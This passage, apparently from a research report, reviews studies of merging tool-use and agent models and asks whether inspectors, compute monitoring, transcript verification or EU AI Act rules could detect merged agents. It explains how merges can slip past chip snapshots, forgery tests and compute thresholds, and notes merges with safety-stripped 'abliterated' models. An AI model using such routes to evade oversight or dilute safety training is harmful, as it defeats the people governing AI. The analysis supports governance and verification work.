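The numerator multiplies the two changes to each weight and adds up the results, and the denominator multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. For the two specialists, it was between 0.06 and 0.10, and a cosine of 0.10 corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees.

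Random vectors with this many dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so McClendon checked that the small cosine reflected learning. Two random LoRA adapters of the same shape had a cosine below 0.0001, while two checkpoints from one specialist's training had a cosine of about 0.8. The cosine between the specialists rose from 0.002 after the first round of training to 0.103 after the ninth, which suggests that they learned something in common, but only a little.

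RAM+ was at a disadvantage because the specialists were trained with LoRA. An adapter changes nearly every number in the weight matrices it is attached to. Both specialists had adapters on the same matrices, and about 65% of their changes fell on the same weights. RAM+ treats these overlapping changes as shared and averages them, which halves each specialist's contribution even though the changes are mostly unrelated. This is much the same dilution that RAM is meant to prevent. It happens because RAM checks only whether an agent changed a weight, not the direction of the change. McClendon's specialists didn't have sparse updates from full RL training, so his result is no reason to doubt RAM on such updates.

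An alternative is to add the two task vectors in full. When they are nearly perpendicular, the sum contains almost all of each with little overlap, and the first-order account of merging predicts the least interference. McClendon didn't report such a merge. He considered merging checkpoints from earlier in training, when the vectors overlapped less, but saw nothing to gain because those specialists had also learned less.

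Partial credit gives a clearer result than completed tasks, and it favours joint training. The joint model scored 8.0 points higher than the RAM+ merge and 9.3 points higher than the TIES merge, and both differences are statistically significant. Both merges scored very close to 45.1%, the midpoint between the specialists' scores. This is about what would happen if averaging the weights had averaged the specialists' competence.

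McClendon warns against reading this as a failure of merging. The medium-task specialist also beat both merges on partial credit, although it completed fewer tasks than either, so the ranking depends on the measure. Choosing the better specialist for each task would give 58.1%, and the joint model did no better overall. These are fair reasons not to credit joint training with discovering a new ability. But RL rewarded the share of checks passed, so partial credit measures what the training was meant to improve, and the merges lost a significant part of it.

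It is hard to judge how far this would generalise from one training run per model. RL results often vary with the random seed, and McClendon says the partial-credit gap could support a claim about capability only if it exceeded the difference between two joint runs. His runs were also short, at about ten rounds each, and the specialists' reward fell after the fifth round. The gap between merging and joint RL could be larger or smaller with longer training or specialists from different domains.

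## How well does merging work on publicly released tool-use models?

In most experiments so far, researchers trained the donor models themselves or picked a few with clearly separate jobs. Yuan and colleagues' RAM, for example, came within about two points of the three public agents it merged, but one wrote code, one called tools and one read long texts. Someone who downloads models without selecting them this way may find that they overlap, conflict or aren't very good.

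### Merging whatever is available

In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took from Hugging Face 12 fine-tuned descendants each of Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B. The 48 descendants varied widely, and included an Italian chat model, a theorem prover, several finance models and a model for judging offers on the television programme *Shark Tank*. For each original model and each merging method, they merged 15 random selections of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 descendants, and then all 12 together. They scored the merged models on 16 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

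The table gives averages over the four original models. Model Stock averages the descendants and then moves the result back towards the original, moving it further the more the descendants differ from each other. The last three methods split each layer's update into its main directions and change the relative strengths of those directions.

| | Merges of 2 that beat the original, % | Change in score, points | Merges of 12 that beat the original, % | Change in score, points |
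|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 49 | −0.02 | 100 | +1.02 |
| TIES | 78 | +0.11 | 75 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | 53 | +0.02 | 100 | +0.13 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | 23 | −4.52 | 100 | +1.07 |
| TSV-Merge | 22 | −1.41 | 0 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | 33 | −0.47 | 0 | −5.36 |

Only 12 of the 48 downloaded models beat the original model they came from, and on average the 48 scored 1.1 points lower. Task arithmetic beat the original whenever it merged six or more of those 12, but even merging all 12 gained only about a point.

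Hitit and colleagues' version of task arithmetic was an average, because they used a setting that divides the sum of the task vectors by the number of models. The task vectors were mostly close to perpendicular. The average of 12 perpendicular vectors of equal length is 29% as long as each of them (1/√12), so the merged model stays near the original and can't get much worse. Averaging preserves improvements that many of the descendants share and shrinks their unrelated changes. This may be why the gains grew as the researchers added more models. When they turned the division off, accuracy fell quickly as the merge coefficient rose.

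Larger coefficients damaged the TIES merges, so the researchers set the coefficient to 0.1. This left only a very small update, which gave TIES less chance to help.

The paper also claims that task arithmetic usually beats the best individual descendant, but this comparison looks faulty. No single descendant should ever beat the best one, yet the paper reports that this happened at rates of 17% to 75%. For Qwen3 4B, it gives the best descendant's score as 54.5%, even though three of the twelve descendants beat the original model's 55.3%.

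These results are discouraging for transferring agentic skill from a large pool of models. If one of 12 donors is an agent, the merge contains a twelfth of its task vector. None of the 16 tests involves tools, so they don't measure how much of any agent's skill survived. The tests are also mostly multiple-choice, and Valero and colleagues' Galician merge did well on such tests even though it could no longer write Galician.

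### Choosing donors by what they are good at

*Souper-Model* (Maiti, Budhiraja and colleagues, 2026) merged models that other groups had trained specifically to call tools. Its method is called Soup of Category Experts (SoCE), after "model soup", a common name for an average of several models' weights. SoCE relies on the fact that a high score in one part of BFCL doesn't guarantee a high score in another. Across the models on the public leaderboard, scores on the different kinds of multi-turn task were almost perfectly correlated (0.96 to 0.98), but scores on the basic multi-turn tasks barely correlated with scores on requests collected from real users (0.07).

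SoCE works as follows:

1. Compute the correlation between every pair of categories, and keep the categories that are only weakly correlated with some other category.
2. For each of these, pick the model with the highest score.
3. Average the chosen models with every combination of weights from 0.1 to 0.9, in steps of 0.1, that adds up to 1. Also try equal weights.
4. Test each merged model on the benchmark and keep the best.

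With three models, step 3 gives 36 mixtures plus the equal one. All the ingredients in the BFCL experiments descend from Llama 3.

| BFCL score, % | 8B models | 70B models |
|---|---|---|
| Best single ingredient (xLAM-2) | 72.4 | 78.5 |
| Equal average of all candidates | 69.8 | 68.3 |
| Equal average of the three that SoCE chose | 74.0 | 78.4 |
| SoCE with tuned weights | 76.5 | 80.7 |

At 8 billion parameters, the tuned merge scored 4.1 points higher than xLAM-2, the best of the models in it. The merge was 70% xLAM-2, 20% ToolACE-2 and 10% watt-tool. At 70 billion parameters, the merge gained about two points. At both sizes, averaging all the candidate models was worse than using xLAM-2 alone, so the choice of models to merge mattered a great deal.

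### How much of the gain comes from tuning on the test?

Maiti and colleagues chose each model's weight in the merge using the same BFCL scores that they report. They acknowledge this and explain that the benchmark has no separate validation questions. Without tuned weights, an equal average of the chosen models kept about 40% of the gain over xLAM-2 at 8 billion parameters and none of it at 70 billion. Even these equal averages benefited from the test scores, which the researchers also used to choose the models.

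To check for overfitting, they tested the merged models on common sense, instruction following and hard reasoning problems, and found no serious losses. But these results don't rule out overfitting, because a model with an inflated BFCL score could still do well on a test of common sense. A different test of tool use, such as Tau2, would be a better check.

Still, some of the 8B improvement is too large to be luck. The table breaks the BFCL results into categories and also shows results for the same three ingredients merged with TIES and DARE.

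| % correct, 8B models | xLAM-2 | ToolACE-2 | watt-tool | SoCE | TIES | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn tasks | 69.5 | 35.8 | 39.5 | 70.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Single calls, written for the test | 84.6 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 84.9 | 75.7 | 79.4 |
| Single calls, from real users | 66.5 | 80.2 | 76.1 | 74.3 | 55.8 | 54.2 |
| Holding back when no tool is relevant | 62.7 | 89.9 | 75.8 | 77.8 | 74.4 | 74.7 |

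The SoCE merge was no better than xLAM-2 at multi-turn tasks. It improved on real users' requests and on recognizing when not to call a tool, where it gained 15 points. In both categories it recovered more than half of ToolACE-2's advantage, although ToolACE-2 supplied only a fifth of the weights. Choosing the best of 37 similar mixtures is very unlikely to produce a 15-point gain by chance. The two-point gain at 70 billion parameters is harder to trust.

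Keeping the multi-turn score is just as impressive. If the merged model's ability were an average of its ingredients' abilities, weighted by their shares of the merge, it would have completed about 60% of these tasks instead of 70%. In *BACAM*, by contrast, ordinary merges of a tool agent and a shopping agent completed at most 2%. SoCE probably did better partly because all its ingredients already called tools and the strongest one made up most of the merge. So SoCE is good evidence that merging can combine the strengths of similar agents, but it doesn't show that merging can turn a model that isn't an agent into one.

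Maiti and colleagues trained about 500 checkpoints, which averaged 49.9% on BFCL, and made about 100 merges at random, which averaged 52.8%. They didn't select the merges by test score, so the gain of almost three points is probably a fairer estimate than results tuned on the test of how much averaging related models helps tool calling.

### When a merge can call tools but not finish

The TIES and DARE merges failed every multi-turn task but got more than three-quarters of the simplest single calls right. If tested only on those calls, the merges would have seemed only slightly worse than the models they were made from.

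Other tests also failed to detect the damage. On TruthfulQA, which measures the probability a model assigns to prewritten answers, both merges scored slightly higher than any of the models they were made from. But on MMLU-Pro, where the model had to write its answer, both scored about 8%, no better than guessing among ten options.

Maiti and colleagues blame the assumptions behind the two methods. They found that the ingredients' task vectors were nearly perpendicular, and that the three models' changes did not all have the same direction in 82% of the weights that changed most. They take this to mean that the models conflict most in the weights that matter most. But three unrelated updates would conflict in 75% of weights by chance, so the conflict was not much greater than chance. The vote in TIES was therefore mostly choosing between unrelated changes.

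The merge coefficient could also be responsible for the collapse. Hitit and colleagues found that as the coefficient rose from 0.1 to 1.9, the update grew larger and TIES merges of public models got steadily worse. An oversized update would produce a collapse this complete, so the result doesn't prove that TIES and DARE fail to combine tool-use models at every setting.

### Agents from different environments

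SoCE merged models that competed on the same benchmark, whereas *ARM* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) merged agents trained for different environments. Its donors were three public agents that the Simia project trained from Qwen3-8B, using SFT on synthetic sessions. One agent handled customer service, another worked with office software, and the third shopped online and operated a computer through typed commands. The researchers repeated the experiment with three Simia agents built on Qwen2.5-7B.

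ARM (Agent-Role Merging) combines whole-model merging with a more local repair. The repair works on neurons, the individual units inside a layer.

1. Make several candidate merges with standard methods, such as averaging, task arithmetic and TIES.
2. Run recorded sessions through every specialist and candidate. For each environment, list the neurons that respond most strongly at the most important tokens, such as those in a tool call or a final answer.
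3. Compare each candidate's lists with the specialists'. The overlap is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either. Keep the candidate with the highest average overlap.
4. Find the environments where this candidate is weak, and copy in the neurons on that specialist's list, with all their weights. Skip any neuron that the candidate relies on in another environment.

For example, if a specialist's list is neurons 1 to 4 and a candidate's is neurons 3 to 6, the lists share two of six neurons, an overlap of 0.33. If the candidate relies on neuron 3 for office work, ARM can copy neurons 1, 2 and 4 from a customer-service specialist but must leave neuron 3 unchanged.

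Step 3 is useful because testing an agent takes much longer than running recorded text through it. In both experiments, the candidate with the highest overlap also had the best average score. This candidate was the plain average for Qwen3 and Model Stock for Qwen2.5.

Neither plain averaging nor Model Stock worked well for both sets of agents. On office work, the plain average scored 49.8% with the Qwen3 agents but 4.8% with the Qwen2.5 agents, while Model Stock scored 3.9% with Qwen3 and 36.4% with Qwen2.5. The same project trained both sets in the same way, so results should vary at least as much when merging downloaded models that are less closely related.

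### Each specialist on its own ground

The table compares the ARM merge with the specialist for each environment. The customer-service tasks come from τ-bench, the predecessor of Tau2.

| Score, % | Qwen3-8B | Its specialist | ARM merge | Qwen2.5-7B | Its specialist | ARM merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 30.5 | 64.8 | 62.9 | 55.9 | 65.6 | 64.2 |
| Operating a computer | 13.2 | 29.2 | 35.4 | 31.2 | 31.2 | 28.5 |
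| Customer service | 32.0 | 43.8 | 28.5 | 18.1 | 28.7 | 22.0 |
| Office software | 2.9 | 37.5 | 44.9 | 24.2 | 40.0 | 40.3 |
| Average of the four | 19.7 | 43.8 | 42.9 | 32.4 | 41.4 | 38.8 |

Shopping and office skills transferred very well, and the Qwen3 merge scored seven points higher than its office specialist. Customer service skills did not transfer well. On those tasks, the Qwen3 merge scored 15 points lower than the customer service specialist and slightly lower than the original Qwen3-8B, which had no Simia training.

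Feng and colleagues emphasise that the neuron transplants improved their merges' results in customer service, the merges' worst environment. The transplants raised the score from 19.1% to 28.5% with Qwen3 and from 16.4% to 22.0% with Qwen2.5. The merges also perform more evenly across environments than the specialists do. The Qwen3 customer-service agent, for instance, scored only 2.9% on office work. But the specialist is still the better choice for someone who needs a customer-service agent.

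The paper's main comparison is more favorable to merging because it includes two environments that none of the specialists was trained for, database queries and the household simulation ALFWorld. Over all six environments, the merges averaged 44.6% with Qwen3 and 45.7% with Qwen2.5. Picking the best of the three specialists for each environment would give 44.2% and 41.2%, respectively.

Most of the Qwen2.5 advantage disappears if one can also pick the original model. Specialist training made the Qwen2.5 agents worse in both new environments, so adding the original model to the choices raises the score from 41.2% to 45.6%, almost the same as the merge's. The merge is still more convenient, because one model can be used without knowing in advance what kind of task is coming. ALFWorld also has only 50 tasks, so each one is worth two percentage points.

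Some of the errors ARM fixed were in formatting. On office work, 9 of the 106 sessions with the unrepaired Qwen2.5 merge ended in output that the testing software couldn't read, often because the model had put one structured command inside another. After the transplants, 5 did. The office score rose by 3.9 points, or about four tasks, so fixing the format could account for most of the gain.

### Finding donors

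Merging software is easy to get. Hitit and colleagues made all their merges with MergeKit and added the newer methods to it, and Feng and colleagues used it for most of the standard merges they compared with ARM. Song and Zheng list Llama, Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma as the main families that researchers merge, but nearly all the public agents in these experiments descend from Llama 3, Qwen2.5 or Qwen3, mostly from the versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

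Maiti and colleagues put the number of Llama derivatives on Hugging Face at almost 150,000. This figure comes from a search for the name, so it includes models of every version, size and purpose, and most pairs of them can't be usefully merged. Probably only a minority are agents. Hitit and colleagues collected 48 models, at least four of which were built for search or tool use, including TxAgent, II-Search-4B and MiroThinker-8B, but they didn't sample the site at random.

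Learning how a donor was made can be harder than finding the donor, because the weights don't record it and the publisher may leave it off the model's page. Maiti and colleagues ask anyone who releases a merged model to disclose the merge and describe it in detail, since research on how the model works could otherwise be misleading. None of these studies counts how many publishers do so.

Whether safety training survives such merges is also uncertain, and the evidence is mostly indirect. One of Huang and colleagues' models gave far more unsafe answers with half a chat vector than with all of it, so averaging a safety-trained model with one that never had such training could make it much less safe. Agents that descend from the same chat model all start with its safety training, and averaging them shouldn't dilute that training unless their later training weakened it. But some developers deliberately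 remove safety training from the models they release. Five of the 48 models in Hitit and colleagues' collection are labelled "abliterated", a community term for models altered to stop refusing requests. Each original model had at least one such descendant, so every merge of all 12 descendants included at least one. The 16 tests didn't measure refusals. Maiti and colleagues advise against merging uncensored models with safety-trained ones, and recommend testing every merged model for safety.

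### Larger models and longer tasks

The largest public tool-use models in these experiments have 70 billion parameters, and all of them are dense, meaning they use every weight for every token. Many of the largest open-weight models are instead mixtures of experts, in which a small part of the network called a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of weights. Merging could be riskier in these models because a small change to the router can send a token to a different block, which could change the output abruptly instead of slightly.

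Companies have merged larger models, but only ones they trained themselves. ByteDance merged specialists to make UI-TARS-2, a mixture-of-experts model with 230 billion parameters, but its report doesn't compare the merged model with those specialists. Maiti and colleagues also mention Command A, a 111-billion-parameter model that Cohere made by merging seven specialists it had trained for that purpose. Neither case shows what would happen if an outsider merged very large agents from different developers.

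The tasks are short as well. Feng and colleagues stopped each ALFWorld attempt after 35 steps. The coding agents in *M2A* took almost 180 steps, but that merge used an agent the researchers had trained themselves. Small losses at each step compound, so a loss too small to notice on any of these benchmarks could make an agent fail at work lasting hours.

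## What can inspecting training runs reveal about a merged model?

Suppose a rule permits AI tools but restricts autonomous agents, and an inspector has complete access to one developer's training records. The natural way to reason from them goes like this:

1. A model gets agentic skill from agentic training, such as RL on web searches or SFT on recorded coding sessions.
2. None of this developer's training runs contained any.
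3. So this developer's model is not an agent.

The argument depends on the unstated assumption that the developer's own training runs produced everything in the model's weights. This is already not entirely true of a model built on someone else's base model, though an inspector can at least ask which base it was. The assumption is even less accurate for a merged model, because merging adds a change from a different training run, which the recipient's own records don't cover.

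The first premise has problems too. Meta's general post-training taught Llama 3 to call tools. A theorem prover that had almost stopped calling tools recovered the ability from 100 examples. An inspector could cover such cases by defining agentic training broadly. But under any definition, the inspector could not infer from a developer's runs alone what training shaped a model's weights.

### A job that takes 22 seconds

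Wang and colleagues, who merged Search-R1 into a vision-language model, timed the merging on a single H20, an Nvidia data-centre chip. Combining two 7-billion-parameter models took 22 seconds with task arithmetic and 7 minutes 3 seconds with TIES. Their own method, OBM, took 6 minutes 46 seconds, plus two and a half minutes to run the calibration questions. In a compute log, a job this short on one chip is hard to distinguish from many other short jobs, such as loading a model to test it.

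*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes in some detail how governments could monitor training through the chips that do it. At random moments, software built into each chip would copy the weights in the chip's memory and store a hash (a short fingerprint) of the copy. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to account for every hash they found by producing a training transcript (the data, the settings and a series of intermediate weights). A registry of chip owners would stop anyone from hiding a stockpile of chips.

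An inspector could learn from a genuine training transcript how much compute the training used in total, what the data contained, and what fraction of the training steps used RL. This is much of what an inspector would want to know about a suspected agent.

The system works well on the very large runs that Shavit designed it for. If a company owns 100,000 chips, examining 771 of them a year gives a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 operations within a month of its end. For a run the size of GPT-3's, about thirty times smaller, inspectors would have to examine 24,300. For smaller jobs, one can estimate the chance of finding at least one snapshot from

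chance = 1 − [1 − x(1 − e^(−ft))]^n

Here n is the number of chips in the job, t is its length in days, f is the number of snapshots per chip per day, and x is the share of all chips that inspectors examine. Shavit's examples use f = 0.1, or one snapshot per chip every ten days.

Training the coding agent in *M2A* took about 960 GPU-hours (eight chips for five days). An inspector who examined one chip in ten would have a 27% chance of finding a trace of it. Even if inspectors examined every chip, the chance would be about one in 39,000 for a 22-second merge and about one in 2,000 for the TIES merge. These figures assume the merge happens on a monitored chip, but MergeKit can merge models on a laptop. Shavit deliberately excludes personal computers from the system because policing them would mean surveilling private citizens.

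Shavit also suggests, in a footnote, taking snapshots while chips run finished models. This would help much more, because the merge takes only seconds, while the merged weights stay in a chip's memory for as long as anyone uses the model. No ordinary training transcript would account for those weights, so the developer would have to explain where they came from. However, a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters also runs on consumer graphics cards, which the system doesn't cover.

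### What a training transcript can prove

Asking for transcripts is only useful if developers can't make them up. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed tests for forged ones. Their cheapest test relies on the fact that a language model briefly memorises what it has just trained on. For a piece of data d and a checkpoint W,

memorisation = (average loss of W on held-out data) − (loss of W on d)

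In an honestly reported run, this number peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d, then slowly falls. Running the new tests on 1% of the data takes about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. A verifier can also look for unusually large jumps between checkpoints and retrain the suspicious segments.

One of the forgeries they tried was effectively a merge. They trained GPT-2 up to its fifth checkpoint, then faked the later ones by taking weighted averages of that checkpoint and the weights they wanted to end with. By choosing the averages carefully, they could make the loss on held-out data look normal. The memorisation test still exposed the fakes, because training on the declared data had not produced them. All the models in these experiments had a billion parameters or fewer, but the result suggests that it would be hard for a developer to hide a merge in the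 middle of a transcript.

Merging after the transcript ends is much easier. The transcript then passes every test, because it is a true account of how the recipient was made. To detect the merge, a verifier has to compare the last checkpoint with the deployed model. If their hashes differ, someone has changed the weights since training. That alone is weak evidence of a merge, since developers also change weights for innocent reasons, such as rounding them to save memory.

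Choi and colleagues also acknowledge that their tests miss small changes to the weights, which an attacker could use to plant a hidden behaviour. RL often leaves most of a model's weights unchanged, so a donor trained by RL might introduce a change too small for the tests to detect, though they didn't test this.

Their method has a more basic problem with RL, because it requires the whole dataset to exist before training starts. To stop a developer from working backwards to a false dataset, it derives the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset, so changing a single example changes both. In RL the model generates its own data during training, and Choi and colleagues say that the protocol doesn't apply. Many of the donors in merging experiments, including Search-R1, learned their skill through RL, so the best-developed way of proving what a model trained on doesn't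 cover the training that an inspector looking for agents would most want to check.

### Three cases

What the records show depends on who trained the donor and whether anyone mentions the merge.

| | Compute logs | Data records | Code and recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer trained both models under inspection | Both training runs | The donor's agentic data | Both training programs, perhaps a merge script |
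| The developer downloaded the donor | The recipient's run only | No agentic data | Perhaps a merge script |
| The developer declared the merge | Whichever runs the developer did itself | The donor's name, but its data only if the donor's maker kept and shared records | The donors, method and coefficients |

In the first case, the inspector has all the evidence but may attribute it to the wrong model. The simplest remedy is to assume that if a developer has trained an agent from some base model, any of the developer's other models from that base could contain the same skill. This would be a heavy burden on a company that makes both tools and agents, because the inspector would suspect every tool it built from the same base as an agent.

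Aguirre's proposal would bar systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A web search agent may be autonomous but narrow, and a chat model may be general but take no actions on its own. An inspector could correctly approve both training runs, and the developer could then merge the two models into something closer to what the proposal would bar. It is uncertain how close the merged model would come, since the Search-R1 merge fell well short of an RL-trained agent.

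That merge is also a real example of the second case, because Wang and colleagues didn't train Search-R1. An audit of their compute logs up to the merge would have shown no agentic training. The OBM version would have left a record of its calibration questions. Task arithmetic doesn't need calibration questions, but the tests used to choose its coefficients would also have left logs.

A merge still leaves ordinary digital evidence, such as a download of about 15 gigabytes, a second set of weights on a disk, and a few lines of configuration. An inspector with access to the developer's machines could search for these. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often substitute for verification technology that doesn't exist yet, and that seems to apply well here. An inventory of every set of weights the developer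 has imported would be more informative than its training logs, though this assumes the developer didn't do the merge somewhere else.

An inspector can easily check a declared merge by obtaining the same donors, repeating the arithmetic and comparing the result with the developer's model. Each merged weight is the sum of a few known numbers, so the two files should match if the inspector uses the same software and numerical precision. (A recipe that uses DARE would have to include the random seed.) If the developer left a donor out of the recipe, the inspector would find out, because the declared donors would give different weights. Retraining a model can't be checked for an exact match in this way, because hardware noise makes two identical runs drift apart.

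This only works if the recipe is complete. ByteDance's report on UI-TARS-2 leaves out each specialist's share in the merge, so nobody could repeat the merge from the report, even with all the specialists.

Repeating the merge also doesn't show what the donor can do. To learn that, the inspector needs the donor's own training records and, if the donor was itself a merge, the records of its donors too. The inspector can trace this history back only to the first model whose maker kept no records or won't share them. If the donor was publicly released, it may be that model, since public releases rarely include training data. The donor's description may not help either, since a vector declared as general chat training can also transfer tool-calling skill.

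### How EU rules count a merge

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. Someone who modifies another company's model can become the provider of the result, but the Act doesn't specify when. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion for this is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

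A merge could satisfy the principle but fall far below the one-third compute threshold. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, so the threshold is 2.4 × 10^23. Adding a task vector takes about 2.4 × 10^10 operations, ten trillion times fewer.

However, training an agent directly would also fall below the threshold. If the 960 GPU-hours for the *M2A* agent were on H100 chips running at full speed (about 10^15 operations per second), they would come to 3.5 × 10^21 operations, or 1.4% of the threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning falls below the threshold and presents this as a way to protect innovation. The threshold is therefore a poor way to detect new agents in general, and merged agents fall even further below it.

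Under the guidelines, a developer who makes a model by merging or averaging weights should count the computing that trained those weights towards the new model's cumulative total. Under the Act, a model whose total exceeds 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, so its developer must evaluate it, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. For distillation, the Commission doesn't count the computing that trained the teacher. Two developers could therefore transfer the same skill from the same model and report very different totals if one merged weights and the other used distillation.

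The annex that contains the merging rule doesn't specify whether the compute used to train a shared base counts once or twice. Suppose that training a base took 6 × 10^24 operations and that two small fine-tuning runs turned it into an agent and a chat model. The merged model is well under the 10^25 threshold if the base counts once, but counting it for both models gives 1.2 × 10^25, which exceeds the threshold with no new training. Counting it once is more sensible, since only one pre-training run took place.

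The other question is whether the rule affects the one-third test. For models without systemic risk, the Commission defines training compute as the computing that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. On a plain reading, that covers the computation for the merge itself but not the computation that trained the donor, so practically no merge would count as a significant modification. If the donor's full training history did count, nearly every merge would qualify, because that history includes pre-training the base model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that without a clear definition of an AI model in the Act, it is uncertain whether some modified models are regulated at all.

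The one-third test applies only to parties other than the model's original provider. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, anything the original provider later does to its model is part of the same model's life cycle and never creates a new model. The summary mentions fine-tuning rather than merging, but the same presumably applies to a company that merges its own agent into its own chat model. The company would have to keep its technical documentation up to date, so that documentation ought to record the merge.

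An outsider who did become a provider would have fairly light duties. Their documentation would cover only the modification, and their public summary of training content would cover only the data used to make it. Someone who merged a downloaded donor might reasonably say they used no data. The donor's maker may have no technical documentation to offer, because the Act exempts open-source models from that requirement unless they pose systemic risk.

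The Commission's guidelines aren't legally binding, and the Commission says it may change its approach as the technology develops. It could rely more on the test of principle when someone merges an agent into a model that wasn't one. Putting the burden on the original developer, which *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) considers, looks less promising. One version would require developers to prevent fine-tuning that uses more than a set amount of computing. But a merge isn't fine-tuning, takes almost no computing, and happens on machines the developer doesn't control once the weights are public.

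### Someone had to train the donor

Merging transfers skill but creates little of it, so someone must have trained the donor model. A regime that inspected every large training run could have observed that training, which would address most of this problem. Inspectors would then base their argument on every developer's large runs instead of one developer's.

The reply is most convincing for the largest models. A donor must have the same architecture as the recipient and usually the same base model, so merging agentic skill into a frontier model requires an agent of the same size. Few organisations could train one, and verification proposals are aimed at those organisations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by RAND researchers and others, divides verification into checking that declared uses of computing follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. It describes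 six largely independent ways to do this, including security features in chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and power meters. If all of these worked, it would be hard to train a frontier-sized donor in secret.

But the same proposal covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months. Pre-training a base model can require that much computing, but turning a small base into an agent takes less. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites a proposal to ban training above 10^24 operations and fine-tuning above 10^23. By a high estimate, each training run for the *M2A* coding agent used 3.5 × 10^21 operations, so 28 such runs would fit under the fine-tuning limit. An inspector who watched only the large runs would see the base being trained but miss the training that made it an agent.

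Lower thresholds would catch more donor models but would require inspecting far more people. The whitelist in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a compromise. If RL weren't on the whitelist, inspectors could detect agentic RL in a medium-sized run. Merging finished models involves no training run to inspect, so the whitelist would have to apply to any method of changing weights.

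The six methods in the RAND paper include some that don't depend on computing, such as whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and intelligence work, and these might uncover a merge that no chip recorded. How well they work depends on how many people know about the merge and how loyal those people are. One person can merge two models, whereas training a large one takes a sizeable team. Governments could also restrict research into better merging methods, since the draft agreement already allows for limits on research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) studies how to verify such limits but doesn't settle which topics they should cover. Limits on merging research would come late, because the standard methods are already public and available in free software.

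Inspections would also come too late for many donors. Search-R1, ToolRL, xLAM-2 and the Simia agents are already public, and inspectors could not recall the copies. They would miss donors trained in countries that stayed out of the regime, too. How much this matters will depend on which base models developers use next. Old task vectors tend to work badly on a base model far from the one they came from, so a developer that pre-trains a new model from scratch would get little from today's agents, while one that keeps building on Llama 3 or Qwen3 could go on using them indefinitely.

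## Can a merge be detected from the finished model?

Training logs and data records can miss a merge, but anyone who uses a merged model has to store its weights, and an inspector who obtains them can learn a good deal. If the inspector also has the base model and the suspected donors, simple algebra may be enough to work out how they were combined. Finding out whether the merged model can still do what its donors could takes a different kind of test.

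### Working out the recipe

In the earlier example, two donors had the task vectors τA = (0.40, −0.10, 0.02, 0.30) and τB = (0.20, 0.30, 0.01, −0.10). Suppose an inspector finds a model with the weights (1.26, 0.68, −0.187, 0.02). Subtracting the base weights gives the difference

δ = (0.26, 0.18, 0.013, 0.02)

If the model is a simple merge of A and B, δ equals aτA + bτB for some coefficients a and b. The inspector can find them by least squares, which means choosing the a and b that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. That leads to two equations:

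a(τA · τA) + b(τA · τB) = τA · δ

a(τA · τB) + b(τB · τB) = τB · δ

With the numbers filled in, they are

0.2604a + 0.0202b = 0.09226

0.0202a + 0.1401b = 0.10413

and the solution is a = 0.3 and b = 0.7. The fit is exact at every weight. At weight 1, for instance, 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.26.

The numbers in this example are invented, but the same calculation works for a model of any size. A match is more convincing in a larger model, because two coefficients are very unlikely to fit billions of weights by accident.

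The fit is easiest when the donors' task vectors are nearly perpendicular, as those of separately trained agents often are, because each coefficient then depends very little on the others. Here the cosine between τA and τB is 0.11, and an inspector who didn't know about donor B would still estimate A's coefficient at 0.35, close to the true 0.30. Donors that resemble each other are harder to separate. McClendon found a cosine of about 0.8 between two checkpoints of the same agent, so an inspector might be confident that a model contains that agent without being sure which checkpoint was used.

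If a donor is unknown, the fit leaves a large remainder. Without τB, the best fit in the example does not explain about two-thirds of δ's squared length. The inspector then knows that something else changed the weights, but not whether it was a second donor or the recipient's own training. A developer can settle this by providing the recipient's final training checkpoint, which the inspector subtracts instead of the base.

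Training after the merge also changes δ. If that change is unrelated to the donor's task vector, it barely moves the estimated coefficient, but training on tasks like the donor's can produce the same result as a small merge. Suppose a developer trains a model on such tasks without merging anything, and the resulting task vector has the same length as the donor's and a cosine of 0.10 with it. The fit then gives the donor a coefficient of 0.10. A coefficient that small is weak evidence of a merge unless the inspector knows what coefficients the fit usually gives for unmerged models trained on similar tasks.

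Merging methods that treat each weight differently also leave a remainder. The TIES merge of A and B described earlier changed the base by (0.30, 0.30, 0, 0.30). A least-squares fit of this change to A and B gives coefficients of 0.63 and 0.77 and leaves 24% of the squared length unexplained. The fit is still a strong hint about the donors, and an inspector who guessed the method and its settings could repeat the merge and get an exact match.

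### Lineage tests that need the weights

All of this requires knowing the base model. If the developer won't disclose it, a lineage test may identify it. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) developed one in *Independence Tests for Language Models* that compares the weights of two models to test whether they started from separate random initialisations.

Their test uses the fact that the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. It has three steps:

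1. For each unit in a layer of one model, find its most similar partner in the same layer of the other model, using every unit once.
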